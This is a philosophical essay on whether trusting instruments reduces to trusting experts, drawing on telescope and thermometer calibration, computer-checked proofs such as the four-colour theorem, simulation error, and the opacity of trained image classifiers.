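Other people did see Jupiter's moons, with very little help from Galileo. Biagioli, in *Replication or Monopoly* (2001), argues that Galileo feared competitors more than disbelief. He published almost nothing about how to build a good telescope, and sent his own to princes and cardinals instead of mathematicians. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in optics or astronomy, built a telescope and saw the moons by May. Kepler saw them around the end of August, through a telescope Galileo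 had made for someone else. The Jesuit mathematicians in Rome confirmed them on 17 December, though their senior member, Christoph Clavius, had remarked that autumn that Galileo must have put the moons into the telescope himself. Biagioli takes the Jesuits' confirmation as a conservative date for the end of the debate. It came nine months after Galileo's announcement, and Jupiter had been too close to the Sun to observe for about two of those months.

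Kepler had accepted the discovery much earlier. He received Galileo's book on 8 April and, according to the introduction to *Kepler's Conversation with Galileo's Sidereal Messenger* (1965), answered it in a letter dated 19 April. He had no suitable telescope yet, so he relied on Galileo's word and on how well the report fitted what he already believed. After he observed the moons himself, he no longer needed Galileo's word that they existed.

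Horky's objection was reasonable in April. A test on bell towers and harbours does not show how an instrument will behave when pointed at a planet, and many scholars believed that the heavens were made of a different kind of matter. Later observations resolved the objection. The moons travelled with Jupiter against the background stars and changed places from night to night. A flaw in Galileo's glass would have put companions beside other bright objects too, and Santini's glass would not have had the same flaw. An astronomer could follow this reasoning without knowing how a lens magnifies.

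### What Kepler's optics added

Kepler's *Dioptrice* appeared in 1611, after the Jesuits' confirmation. Antoni Malet, in a chapter of the volume by van Helden and colleagues, calls it the first theoretical explanation of the Dutch telescope. Kepler started from the approximate rule that light entering glass at up to 30 degrees from the perpendicular continues inside at two-thirds of that angle. At 30 degrees the rule gives 20, while the modern law gives about 19.5 for ordinary glass. He used the rule to prove that a lens curved equally on both sides brings parallel rays together at a distance equal to its radius of curvature.

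Kepler then explained how the two lenses work together. The convex lens makes the rays converge too much for the eye, and the concave lens makes them spread too much. At the right separation these faults cancel and the eye sees clearly. The object looks bigger because it takes up a wider angle at the eye. Kepler also proved that a more strongly curved eyepiece or a less strongly curved objective gives more magnification. But he had no rule for calculating the right separation, and his account of the telescope did not include the optical images that later theories use, which arrived in the 1660s.

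The theory helped people reason about untried designs. Carlo Manzini, who published a treatise on telescope-making in 1660, knew from Kepler's results that adding a certain convex lens would make a telescope shorter and reduce its magnification. He still positioned the eyepiece by trial and error. So Duede is right that reliance came before explanation, but the phrase "seventeenth-century astronomers" is too broad. Malet shows that *Dioptrice* had many readers, and they had an incomplete explanation from 1611.

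### The circle in testing a thermometer

The Venetians could check the telescope by going to Chioggia, but nobody can check a thermometer by observing temperature directly. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a maker has to raise its temperature in equal steps and measure the column each time. Knowing that the steps are equal takes a thermometer, and the same question arises about whatever substance is inside that one. Hasok Chang examines this circularity in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history and philosophy of thermometry.

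A maker marks three sealed thermometers, one containing mercury, one alcohol and one water, at 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into 100 equal parts. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because the maker put the marks there. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26, so at most one of them is right.

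In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which ought to give a temperature halfway between them. Mercury came closest to the expected reading. But De Luc assumed that the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, and he could not test this without a thermometer he already trusted.

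Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist working in the 1840s, avoided assumptions of this kind as far as he could. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. Those made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at around 350, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and some kinds expand more than others. Regnault also tested air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of a fixed quantity of enclosed air. These agreed to within a fraction of a degree even when he filled them with air at very different densities, so he preferred them.

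The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it cannot show that one is correct, since all air thermometers might be wrong in the same way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, provided further support when he used thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Air thermometers needed only small corrections to match that definition. Regnault had a good reason to choose air before this theory was available, and the theory later gave physicists a better one.

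Regnault's results also bear on Duede's remark that mercury will always expand at the same rate when heated. Mercury behaves the same way every time, which makes a thermometer repeatable. But this does not mean that equal distances on the scale are equal steps in temperature, or that two mercury thermometers will agree.

### How calibration establishes a range

Suppose a technician calibrates a new clinical thermometer by putting it in a water bath beside a reference thermometer and taking ten readings at each of 35, 37, 39 and 41 degrees. At the three lower temperatures, the new thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high on average, and individual readings stay within 0.1 degrees of that average. At 41 degrees, it reads half a degree too low. The technician can subtract 0.1 degrees to correct the steady error, then certify the thermometer as accurate to within 0.1 degrees between 35 and 39 degrees,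 but not above.

Next the technician repeats the comparison under different conditions, such as in a colder room, with a nearly flat battery, or with another thermometer from the same batch. These tests show which conditions the certificate's reliability claim has to include. The technician repeats the whole comparison a year later in case the thermometer has drifted. The reference thermometer needs its own calibration against a better one, and so on back to fixed points such as the freezing point of water.

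Comparisons are more informative when the instruments work on different principles, because they are then less likely to share an error. Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope*, gives the example of the mesosome, a structure that electron microscopists thought they saw inside bacteria. Several lines of evidence eventually persuaded them that the way they prepared their specimens had produced it. Allchin also adopts the philosopher Ian Hacking's advice to interfere with a specimen as well as look at it. If an experimenter makes a known change to the specimen and the image changes as expected, the experimenter has some reason to think that the image depends on the specimen.

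### Physical processes and procedures

Duede explains that calibration works so well for instruments such as telescopes and thermometers because they are physically mediated, meaning that a physical process connects the thing measured to the reading. In a Geiger counter, a tube holds an inert gas with an electric field across it. Ionizing radiation passing through the tube frees an electron from the gas. The field accelerates this electron, which frees others, which free more in turn, and the avalanche produces a charge large enough to measure.

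A theoretically mediated instrument, such as a statistical technique or a computer simulation, gets its result by carrying out a procedure. Duede holds that people who rely on such an instrument must know what the procedure is, what principles it applies and when those principles hold. Many instruments combine detection with a procedure of this kind. An MRI scanner, for example, detects signals from the body and then computes a picture from them.

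To rely on a physically mediated instrument, users need only good reason to believe that some continuous physical process links the event to the reading, and that somebody has established the limits within which the instrument behaves consistently. They do not need to know what the process is. Physicists know in detail how a Geiger counter works, but early users of mercury thermometers knew little more than that the column rose when things got hotter.

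If this is right, the accepted view sets too strict a standard for physical instruments, and so does the reasons version of the reduction if giving reasons means retracing how the instrument produced its output. The vouching version is unaffected, because Santini could vouch for his telescope without being able to explain it.

### Calibration as the work of experts

A defender of the reduction can reply that calibration is expert work and that nearly everyone learns its results from experts. Physicists who never visited Regnault's laboratory had to rely on his published tables. On this view, Hardwig's chain of authority has another link, which is the person who tests the instrument rather than the person who understands it.

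This is true of most users, including most scientists. The historian Steven Shapin, whom Allchin discusses, holds that no culture can have knowledge without a social system of trust. Allchin agrees that scientists judge reports by who made them, but regards this as a short-cut, like a blind person's cane, which saves the person from finding obstacles by walking into them. A scientist's credibility is a useful guide only if the reports of credible scientists usually turn out to be correct, and somebody has to check some of them directly to find that out. So scientists can consider credibility first even if the justification doesn't ultimately rest on it.

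Imagining the experts discredited gives different results for the individual and the community. Suppose it had emerged in December 1610 that Galileo was a habitual liar. A courtier who had only Galileo's word would have lost all reason to believe in Jupiter's moons. Astronomers as a group would have lost very little, because Santini and the Jesuits had seen the moons too. If Santini and the Jesuits had also turned out to be liars, anyone with a good telescope could have looked again.

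Experts still have to judge what counts as agreement. Regnault had to decide that a fraction of a degree was close enough and that several degrees was not, and astronomers had to decide how much the failure in Bologna mattered. Other experts can dispute these judgements, but they settle the matter by taking more readings. Whether Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed did not depend on what he believed. The community's justification ultimately rests on how the instruments behave when people compare them with each other and with the world, even though almost everyone learns about that behaviour from someone else.

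### Outside the tested range

An instrument usually keeps giving readings outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Chang discusses a case from the winter of 1734–35, when the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120 degrees Fahrenheit at Yeniseisk in Siberia. Mercury freezes at about −38 and shrinks as it freezes, so the column had kept falling after it stopped measuring the temperature.

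Galileo's telescope had a similar limit. In the summer of 1610 it showed him Saturn as three bodies, a large one with a smaller one on each side. The small ones never moved, and in 1612 they disappeared. They were Saturn's ring, which his telescope could not show clearly and which vanished from view when it turned edge-on to the Earth. Galileo assumed they were satellites and, according to van Helden, predicted their return with remarkable accuracy. Neither the telescope's success with Jupiter nor this successful prediction showed that it was reliable for Saturn.

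Calibration results alone don't show how far beyond the tested conditions an instrument will keep working. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, notes that traditional accounts of measurement assume a fixed, physically grounded relation between the thing measured and the reading, which trained models lack. When the relation is physical, someone who understands it can often predict where the instrument will fail.

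A Geiger counter's tube cannot respond for a short time after each count. Suppose this dead time is a ten-thousandth of a second. If the tube registers *m* counts a second, it is unresponsive for *m*/10,000 of each second, so when *n* particles a second would otherwise trigger it, *m* = *n*(1 − *m*/10,000). At 100 particles a second the counter registers about 99, and a technician who tests it at that rate will certify it as accurate to 1%. At 100,000 particles a second it registers only about 9,100, so a user who relies on the certificate without knowing about the dead time would underestimate the radiation by a factor of eleven.

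## Simulations and computer proofs too long for anyone to follow

Someone who understands a Geiger counter can predict that it will undercount when radiation is intense. Programmers ought to understand a computer program even better, because people chose every rule in it, and they can explain any single step. But a computer may apply those rules billions of times in one run, which is too many steps for anyone to read through, so it is unclear whether the programmers could give first-order reasons for the output. Philosophers first argued about this over a mathematical proof, which is a simpler case than a weather simulation because nobody has to ask whether the program's assumptions match the world.

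### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map (Wilson 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). This led to the question of whether four colours are always enough to give neighbouring regions different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are.

Appel and Haken's proof works by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one, with as few regions as possible. This map could not contain a region with only three neighbours, because erasing one of that region's borders would give a smaller map, for which four colours would be enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a fourth for the region once its border was restored. Mathematicians call an arrangement like this reducible. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at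 least one arrangement from a list, and that every arrangement on the list is reducible, so no such map exists. According to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), the list had 1,834 entries.

Showing that a large arrangement is reducible is fairly straightforward but extremely long. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* that the number of cases grows with the number of regions around the arrangement and reaches about 20 million when there are 14. A shorter proof from 1995 used 633 arrangements, 137 of them surrounded by 14 regions. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check their proof without a computer.

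Mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection that at an early talk at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. The younger listeners had reason to doubt hand calculation. Any mathematician could read Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof in full, yet it took ten years for someone to notice that it missed some cases. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, adds that people found several small errors in the part of the 1976 proof that Appel and Haken had done by hand.

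Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct the argument, a traditional proof is convincing, can be written in formal symbols, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, so mathematicians run a computer to do the part they cannot go through, and they trust the computer because of experience with hardware and programs. Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem partly from experience, which is not how people traditionally knew theorems.

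If this is right, a mathematician who believes the theorem relies on an instrument much as a nurse relies on a thermometer. The belief depends on the claim that carefully written programs seldom give false outputs. The vouching version of the reduction easily accounts for this, since a programmer can vouch for a program, but the reasons version does not, because no person has worked through the cases.

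Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. On his view, a proof that only a brilliant colleague can follow, or that only a computer can check, is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that calculation by hand has an empirical side too, so the computer added nothing new. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem partly from experience, but pointed out that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a mathematician's.

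Teller is right about what a proof is, but the reduction concerns what justifies people in believing a proof, which depends on the checking. Detlefsen and Luker's reply is a bigger problem for the reduction than for Tymoczko. An accountant who adds up a hundred figures by hand also depends on being good at addition. If experts' own calculations need a record of reliability, it is less obvious that reliance on a calculating machine should reduce to reliance on experts.

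### Burge on memory, messages and machines

Tyler Burge gave a different account of what the users of a computer proof rely on, starting with memory. A mathematician at step 40 of a proof needs a result from step 12 and remembers having proved it. Burge held in 1993 that the reasoning at step 12 still justifies the mathematician in using the result. Memory only keeps the result available, and the mathematician does not need the extra premise "my memory is usually right". Burge called such a process purely preservative and wrote that it "adds no force to a justification or entitlement", in a passage quoted in Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*. As *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) notes, the strength of the justification then does not depend on how reliable the process is, although someone who discovers that their memory is failing can no longer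 rely on it.

Burge thought that conversation, like memory, can preserve a justification. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, quotes Burge's Acceptance Principle, which entitles people to accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. A student who hears a theorem from a teacher can then share the teacher's mathematical justification. But if the teacher defends the theorem by citing Pythagoras's reputation, Alvarado explains, this adds a new, empirical reason, and the message no longer just preserves the original justification. Burge also warned that purely rational knowledge passes between people only in special cases.

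In 1998 Burge extended the account to computer proofs. On this view, Appel and Haken's program does the reasoning they would have done themselves, so they may accept its printout much as they accept their own memories, as long as nothing suggests a fault. They did have to test the computer, but a defender of Burge can say that the tests showed only that it was fit for the job, and that the reason for believing the theorem is still mathematical.

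This seems to help the reduction, because the machine then only transmits people's reasoning, as a telephone line does. But a telephone line carries what a person has said, and the mathematician at step 40 did go through step 12. Nobody went through the 20 million cases for one of the large arrangements, so the computer's result that the arrangement is reducible does not preserve an earlier justified belief. Appel and Haken were justified in trusting the rules, and the computer used those rules to reach a result they did not yet know.

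### The clerk and the till

Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms addressed this difficulty for simulations in 2014. They accept that a simulation transforms content as well as passing it on, but argue that users can still be entitled to rely on it.

Barberousse and Vorms give as one example a shop clerk with a till. Suppose the clerk enters prices of 2.40, 3.15 and 1.99, and the till shows 7.54, a figure that was in none of the entries. If the clerk's job is to collect whatever the till shows, the clerk only has to read the display. They argue that even a clerk who wants to know the true sum of the prices is entitled to rely on the till. The shop's manager wants to know that the customer has paid for what is in the basket, so must make sure that the till works, and may in turn be entitled to rely on the company that supplies it. How much a machine's opacity matters therefore depends on what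 its user is trying to find out.

The manager's reliance on the company looks like a link in Hardwig's chain of authority. The clerk can also add up the prices on paper if the total looks wrong, but a forecaster cannot redo a storm simulation by hand.

A forecaster also needs to know about the weather, not just what some equations imply. Alvarado describes Barberousse and Vorms as holding that the evidence about the world comes from the equations and observations, and that scientists need no further evidence that the computer has processed them properly unless they have reason to doubt it. Barberousse and Vorms compare this with believing an expert without access to the expert's thoughts. They think that rejecting every entitlement to trust without such further evidence would undermine most of what people learn from textbooks and each other.

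In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, Parker (2020) describes the forecaster's evidence without relying on entitlements. Suppose a reliable weather model predicts 22 degrees for tomorrow. Parker argues that this output is higher-order evidence, meaning that it indicates there is other evidence for 22 degrees. That other evidence is the recent observations that went into the model, which bear on tomorrow's temperature because the weather follows regular laws. Parker compares the output to a pathologist's statement that a tumour is benign, from which the patient learns that there is medical evidence that it is benign.

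The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out a difference that matters to the reduction. The pathologist has looked at the medical evidence and seen what it supports, but none of the people who collected the weather observations has seen that they support 22 degrees. So there can be first-order reasons for an output even though nobody can give them.

### Why scientists need more than an entitlement

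Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject the appeal to entitlements and argue that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. Alvarado's dissertation makes the case at length.

Alvarado thinks that scientific inquiry exists partly to overcome the limits of everyday belief, so it should not borrow everyday standards. A driver with a green light may expect the cars on the other road to stop without any evidence about their drivers, but scientists at a conference question each other's methods and do not simply accept the results. Burge defended reliance on memory and speech partly because people could hardly reason or learn without them. The same defence is not available for simulations, because people knew a great deal before there were any.

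A computer cannot follow a continuous equation exactly, so programmers discretize it, replacing it with small steps. Suppose a storm weakens continuously at a rate of 100% of its current strength per day. The exact solution leaves it with 36.8% of its strength after one day. A program that uses steps of a tenth of a day gets 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 34.9%. With steps of a hundredth of a day, it gets 36.6%. With steps of three days, it subtracts three times the storm's current strength at each step, so the strength goes from 1 to −2, then to 4, then to −8. The equation is equally well justified in every case, but the step size, which programmers choose partly by what their computers can handle, needs a separate justification.

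Rounding causes further small errors, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Programmers also make mistakes. Alvarado cites Jack Horner and John Symons's review of studies from 1978 to 2018, which found one to two errors per 100 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 500,000 lines would contain 5,000 to 10,000 errors, though many might never affect an output.

These arguments are convincing for the scientists who build and test a simulation. Barberousse and Vorms could reply that the entitlement they describe lapses when there is reason for doubt. But a known error rate is surely a reason to doubt almost any large program, so scientists would need positive evidence on either account.

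Members of the public are in a different position, as Alvarado accepts. Someone who hears a hurricane warning believes the meteorologist and may not know that a simulation exists, so the listener's reliance on the simulation reduces to reliance on an expert, in the vouching sense. The meteorologist cannot treat the simulation as one more expert, and has to know how it has performed and whether its methods are sound. The meteorologist's own reliance rests largely on comparing forecasts with the weather, and anyone can use such comparisons. Parker imagines a layperson who learns from a website that a certain system usually predicts the next day's temperature to within a few degrees, and so needs no opinion about the people who made it.

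Claus Beisbart proposed a middle position in 2017. He held that a scientist who is justified in believing the equations may infer that the results are right, given sufficient reason to think that the simulation works as intended and that any errors are small. Alvarado objects that whether the errors are small is exactly what scientists have to find out.

### Why nobody can test every path

Testing would show whether a program is correct if programmers could test every path through it. A program branches wherever its next step depends on a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the ground is below freezing. One branch allows two paths, and a second, independent branch doubles the number to four. With *n* independent branches there are 2*ⁿ* paths.

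Ten two-way branches in a program give 1,024 paths, which a computer can test almost instantly. Thirty give about a billion. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion paths a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. *Can we trust Big Data?*, by Symons and Alvarado, reports that Symons and Horner call this the path complexity catastrophe.

Programmers can run every line of the program without coming close to testing every path. Two tests, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no, take each of the hundred branches both ways. But neither will reveal a fault that occurs only when the answer is yes at branch 7 and no at branch 52. Random tests would find that fault quickly, since a quarter of all paths have this combination, but a fault that needs particular answers at twenty branches would turn up in only about one random test in a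 million.

Programmers need far fewer tests if they can keep parts of the program separate. Suppose they divide the hundred branches evenly among ten modules, and each module can affect the others only through a few values that the programmers can check. They can then test each module's 1,024 paths separately, which makes 10,240 tests in all. So how hard a program is to test depends a great deal on how people designed it.

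### A new epistemology or better engineering

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that simulations raise no new philosophical problems. Long before computers, scientists had to ask whether a model resembled its target closely enough. Humphreys replied that year that simulations are new in an important way, because no human can examine the process that produces the output. Epistemology has traditionally assumed that the knower is human, and Humphreys thinks it now needs an account of knowledge that is not centered on human abilities. He also thinks that what scientists can do in practice matters more than what they could do in principle.

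Frigg and Reiss are right that most ways of checking a simulation are old, such as comparing its outputs with observations or known solutions. But the steps that Humphreys points to remain unexamined even after these checks. That is a problem for the reasons version of the reduction, but not for the vouching version, which needs only the checks.

Julian Newman replied to Humphreys and others in a 2016 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), blaming opacity in simulations on developers who neglect good software engineering rather than on the limits of the human mind. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg had argued that when a climate model fits the data badly, scientists cannot tell which part is at fault, because the parts interact constantly and contain improvised fixes, some inherited from older models. Newman regards this as a familiar result of bad design. Newman cites a study by Li and colleagues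 that followed a large commercial program through six releases over 17 years. Faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80% of these multi-component faults were in 20% of the components, which suggests that better design could have prevented many of them.

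Some evidence goes against Newman's low opinion of scientific programmers. Newman discusses a study by Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook in which three climate models compared well with three open-source projects on the number of recorded defects relative to their size. But the teams may have recorded defects differently, so the result is not strong.

Newman holds that people can survey a model without being able to perform its calculations at a computer's speed. That is true of the program, but the run is still too long for anyone to follow. Kathleen Creel similarly distinguishes between understanding an algorithm, its code and a particular run. For the vouching version, understanding the program matters most. An engineer who knows that the time step must be short can say where the simulation will fail, much as a physicist can for a Geiger counter. Durán and Formanek go further in *Grounds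 for trust* (2018) by basing trust in simulations on the reliability of the process, even where it is opaque.

### Could someone do it by hand in principle?

A defender of the reasons version might say that the programmers could in principle give first-order reasons for the output, since a person could carry out every step. For the 1995 proof of the four-colour theorem, this would mean working through about 20 million cases for each of the 137 largest arrangements, or 2.7 billion altogether. A person who spent one minute on each case and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 23,000 years.

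Ten thousand people could check all the cases in a little over two years. But if each made one mistake in every 10,000 cases, the finished work would contain about 270,000 mistakes. Each person would also have to trust the work of the other 9,999. The mathematicians would then have a weaker reason to believe the theorem than they have now from the computer.

So an expert who could give the reasons "in principle" would have to live for thousands of years and never make a mistake. No real expert is like that, and it is hard to see how a user's justification could depend on reasons that only such a person could give. If the reasons version counts these as reasons an expert could give, it is true of computer proofs only because it is no longer about real experts.

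The idea is still partly right. A mathematician who wonders why the computer passed a particular case can work through it on paper. A mercury thermometer can't be checked this way because it doesn't carry out a series of inferences. Experts can therefore give reasons for any single step in the computation, though not for all the steps together. If they check 1,000 cases at random and find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the cases are wrong. That error rate might be acceptable in a forecast, but even one wrong case could invalidate a proof.

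### What remains after a computer has checked a proof

Appel suggested that readers with doubts could run a check program of their own. Gonthier thinks running the same code several times is weak evidence, because it cannot reveal a programmer's mistake. Since the 1970s computer scientists have developed a better method, the formal proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. One such rule allows "B" to follow from "A" and "if A then B", and a computer can apply it just by comparing symbols.

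In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove formally that part of the 1995 program was correct. He succeeded, but this raised the question of whether the formal description of the program's task was right. He decided that the only solution was to formalise the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005 using a checker called Coq.

According to Gonthier, people who accept the theorem on this basis still rely on the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that turned Coq into machine code. None of them was made for the four-colour theorem, and many people use them for other work, which would probably have exposed any serious faults. Coq can also write out the logical steps of the proof for a different program to check. The designers of proof checkers keep the essential part of the code small. In HOL Light, that part has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust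 a mathematical proof*, so people can check it by hand.

People also need to check the formal statement of the theorem. In Gonthier's proof, this means reading about 200 lines, which define real numbers, maps, adjacent regions and so on. Nobody needs to review the remaining 60,000 or so lines for correctness. The definitions need care because a computer cannot check whether they match what their author meant. If regions counted as adjacent when they touched at a single point, a pie cut into six slices would need six colours, and the theorem would be false. A mistake that made the theorem trivially true would be harder to notice. If the definition of a map accidentally covered only maps with four regions or fewer, Coq would accept a correct proof, but that proof would not establish the theorem for maps in general.

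Tymoczko could still say that experience plays a part, and Gonthier would agree, since people establish that a checker works by running it on many inputs. This is calibration again, but of one small program that serves for thousands of theorems. The checker's result also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a reader who has run it has no less reason to accept the proof after learning that its author is a fraud. A reader who distrusts the people who wrote the checker can use a different one.

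A much larger case came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects who deserves credit but not whether the theorem is true, and a reader can believe the theorem without knowing who is right or how the agents found the proof.

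The reader still has to read the formal statement. OpenAI's proof is about a fluid under a smooth outside force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that blow-up can happen with no outside force. It too has a computer-checkable version, which the mathematician Terence Tao described that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The two theorems concern equations that differ by one term. A checker would accept a correct proof of either, so only someone who reads the statement and understands the notation can tell which theorem a given proof establishes. Most people will neither read the statement nor run a checker, so they depend on the word of those who have.

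Such dependence need not remain in the case of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about maps that use polynomials to turn each point into another. One such map takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, from (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*), takes every point back to where it started. The conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its determinant is a constant other than zero. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Tao remarked that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that nobody was likely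 to have found it by brute force.

To verify a counterexample of this kind, a reader calculates the determinant and sees that the variables cancel, leaving a constant. The reader then substitutes two different points and sees that the map sends both to the same place, so it has no inverse. A reader who has done this has their own first-order reasons to accept the counterexample. They have relied on their own algebra, not on a checking program or anyone's word, and they do not need to know how the model came up with the polynomials.

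## Trained models whose own developers cannot explain their outputs

If a model finds a counterexample in algebra, a reader can check it on paper, so it does not matter how the model found it. When a scanner's software labels a tumor malignant, a biopsy can check the result, but a patient who agrees to surgery without waiting for the biopsy is relying on whatever went on inside the software. Duede thinks scientists are in the same position whenever they treat a model's outputs as findings without being able to verify them independently.

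Duede rejects the familiar grounds on which people might believe such a model. The model may have a good record. It may resemble a Geiger counter, which a physical process connects to the world, or a simulation, which applies known principles, or an expert, who has reasons. The comparison with a Geiger counter fails because no physical process directly connects a model's output to the world. The other grounds fail because people cannot find out certain things about the model.

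### What a test score leaves open

The record of deep learning in general is weak evidence of how reliable any one model is, partly because nobody has access to all the failed attempts. Developers instead look at how the particular model does on test data. For an image classifier, they set aside some photographs at random before training. The proportion of these that the model classifies correctly is an estimate of how often it will be right about other photographs from the same source. Duede accepts that a model can have an excellent record on such tests. But two models with equal records can behave differently once people start using them.

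Suppose that doctors at the hospitals that supplied the photographs often drew ink rings around suspicious spots. Two models might each get 90% of the test photographs right, one by responding to ragged borders and the other partly by responding to ink. The test photographs contain the same kind of rings as the training photographs, so you can't tell the models apart by their scores. In a screening clinic where nobody draws rings, the model that responds to ink would miss many cancers. Computer scientists call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test but differ in ways that matter when the models are used.

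Alexander D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect in a 2020 paper on underspecification that Duede cites. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, a number that sets things like the starting weights and the order of the pictures. On ordinary test pictures, the copies scored about 76% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated pictures, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points, so copies that had scored almost the same on the ordinary test now differed more widely. The researchers found a similar pattern in models that detect diabetic eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

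Later work suggests that test scores predict performance better under some changes of setting than others. John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that models with better ordinary test scores also did better, by a fairly predictable amount, on several kinds of new data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data. A test score is therefore better evidence of performance on new data than D'Amour's result alone would suggest, but users cannot tell from the score which kind of change they are facing.

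Duede also doubts test scores because real data are often fat-tailed. In such data, each extreme case is rare, but together they are common enough that the variance, a standard measure of spread, may have no definite value. A large test set can contain many extreme cases and still miss most of those that exist.

This is a serious problem for a model that predicts a quantity such as flood damage, because one very bad prediction can outweigh a thousand good ones. It is less serious for a scanner whose answers are either right or wrong. If the scanner is wrong about 50 of 500 randomly chosen patients at a clinic, its error rate at that clinic is very probably between 7% and 13%, even if some of the patients have very unusual skin. But an unusual patient can learn very little from this average. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain kind of spot, there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 had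 it.

So the nurse who compared the scanner with 500 biopsies still has good grounds for relying on it, as long as the software and the kind of patient stay the same. The company's engineers, who tested it on photographs from specialist hospitals, have much weaker grounds for vouching for it in a screening clinic. Duede's argument about past success therefore limits the version of the reduction that depends on experts vouching for the instrument, but does not refute it. Somebody has to test the model where people will use it, and the test does not show that the model is reliable far beyond that setting.

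*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) reports Ortmann's view that relying on AI requires only established reliability. The paper replies that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding, and depending on outputs nobody understands leaves a gap in the community's understanding. This is a fair point about science, but a patient mainly needs to know whether a spot is malignant, and can leave the explanation to dermatologists. The paper allows that reliability may be enough for that kind of knowledge.

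### No physical link and no known principles

When radiation passes through a Geiger counter's tube, a charge forms by physical necessity. The scanner's photograph is also produced physically, by light from the skin, but a mathematical function then turns the photograph into the word "malignant". Although the function runs on a physical computer, Duede points out that its reliability does not come from the computer, because a person with enough time could calculate the same output by hand. Knowing that the electronics work is therefore no reason to think that the function's output is correct.

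Duede holds that a physical connection, even one that nobody understands, gives people a reason to expect the same behaviour under the same conditions. A trained model also gives the same output for the same input, but it is hard to know which inputs count as similar. Koskinen describes a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print. When someone photographs a scene containing the patch, image classifiers label the picture "toaster", more or less regardless of the lighting, the camera angle and the other objects present. A person would see the same scene with a sticker in it. Nobody who had tested the classifiers only on ordinary photographs would have expected this failure, and it is still not entirely clear why the patch works.

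Žliobaitė nevertheless counts trained models as instruments, and calls them "learned measurement instruments" because they get their measurement function from data. The disagreement is mostly about classification, since Žliobaitė agrees that such instruments challenge the usual assumptions about uncertainty and responsibility.

Simulations are a closer comparison. Scientists know what procedure a trained model carries out, which calculations it performs, and how to program it. According to Duede, people who rely on a simulation also know what principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. They can say that one number represents the air pressure over Lisbon at noon and that a particular line of code applies a law of motion to it. The developers of the skin scanner can print out any weight in the network, but they generally cannot say whether it relates to borders, colour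 or ink.

Duede states this difference in terms that Kathleen Creel introduced in 2020. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

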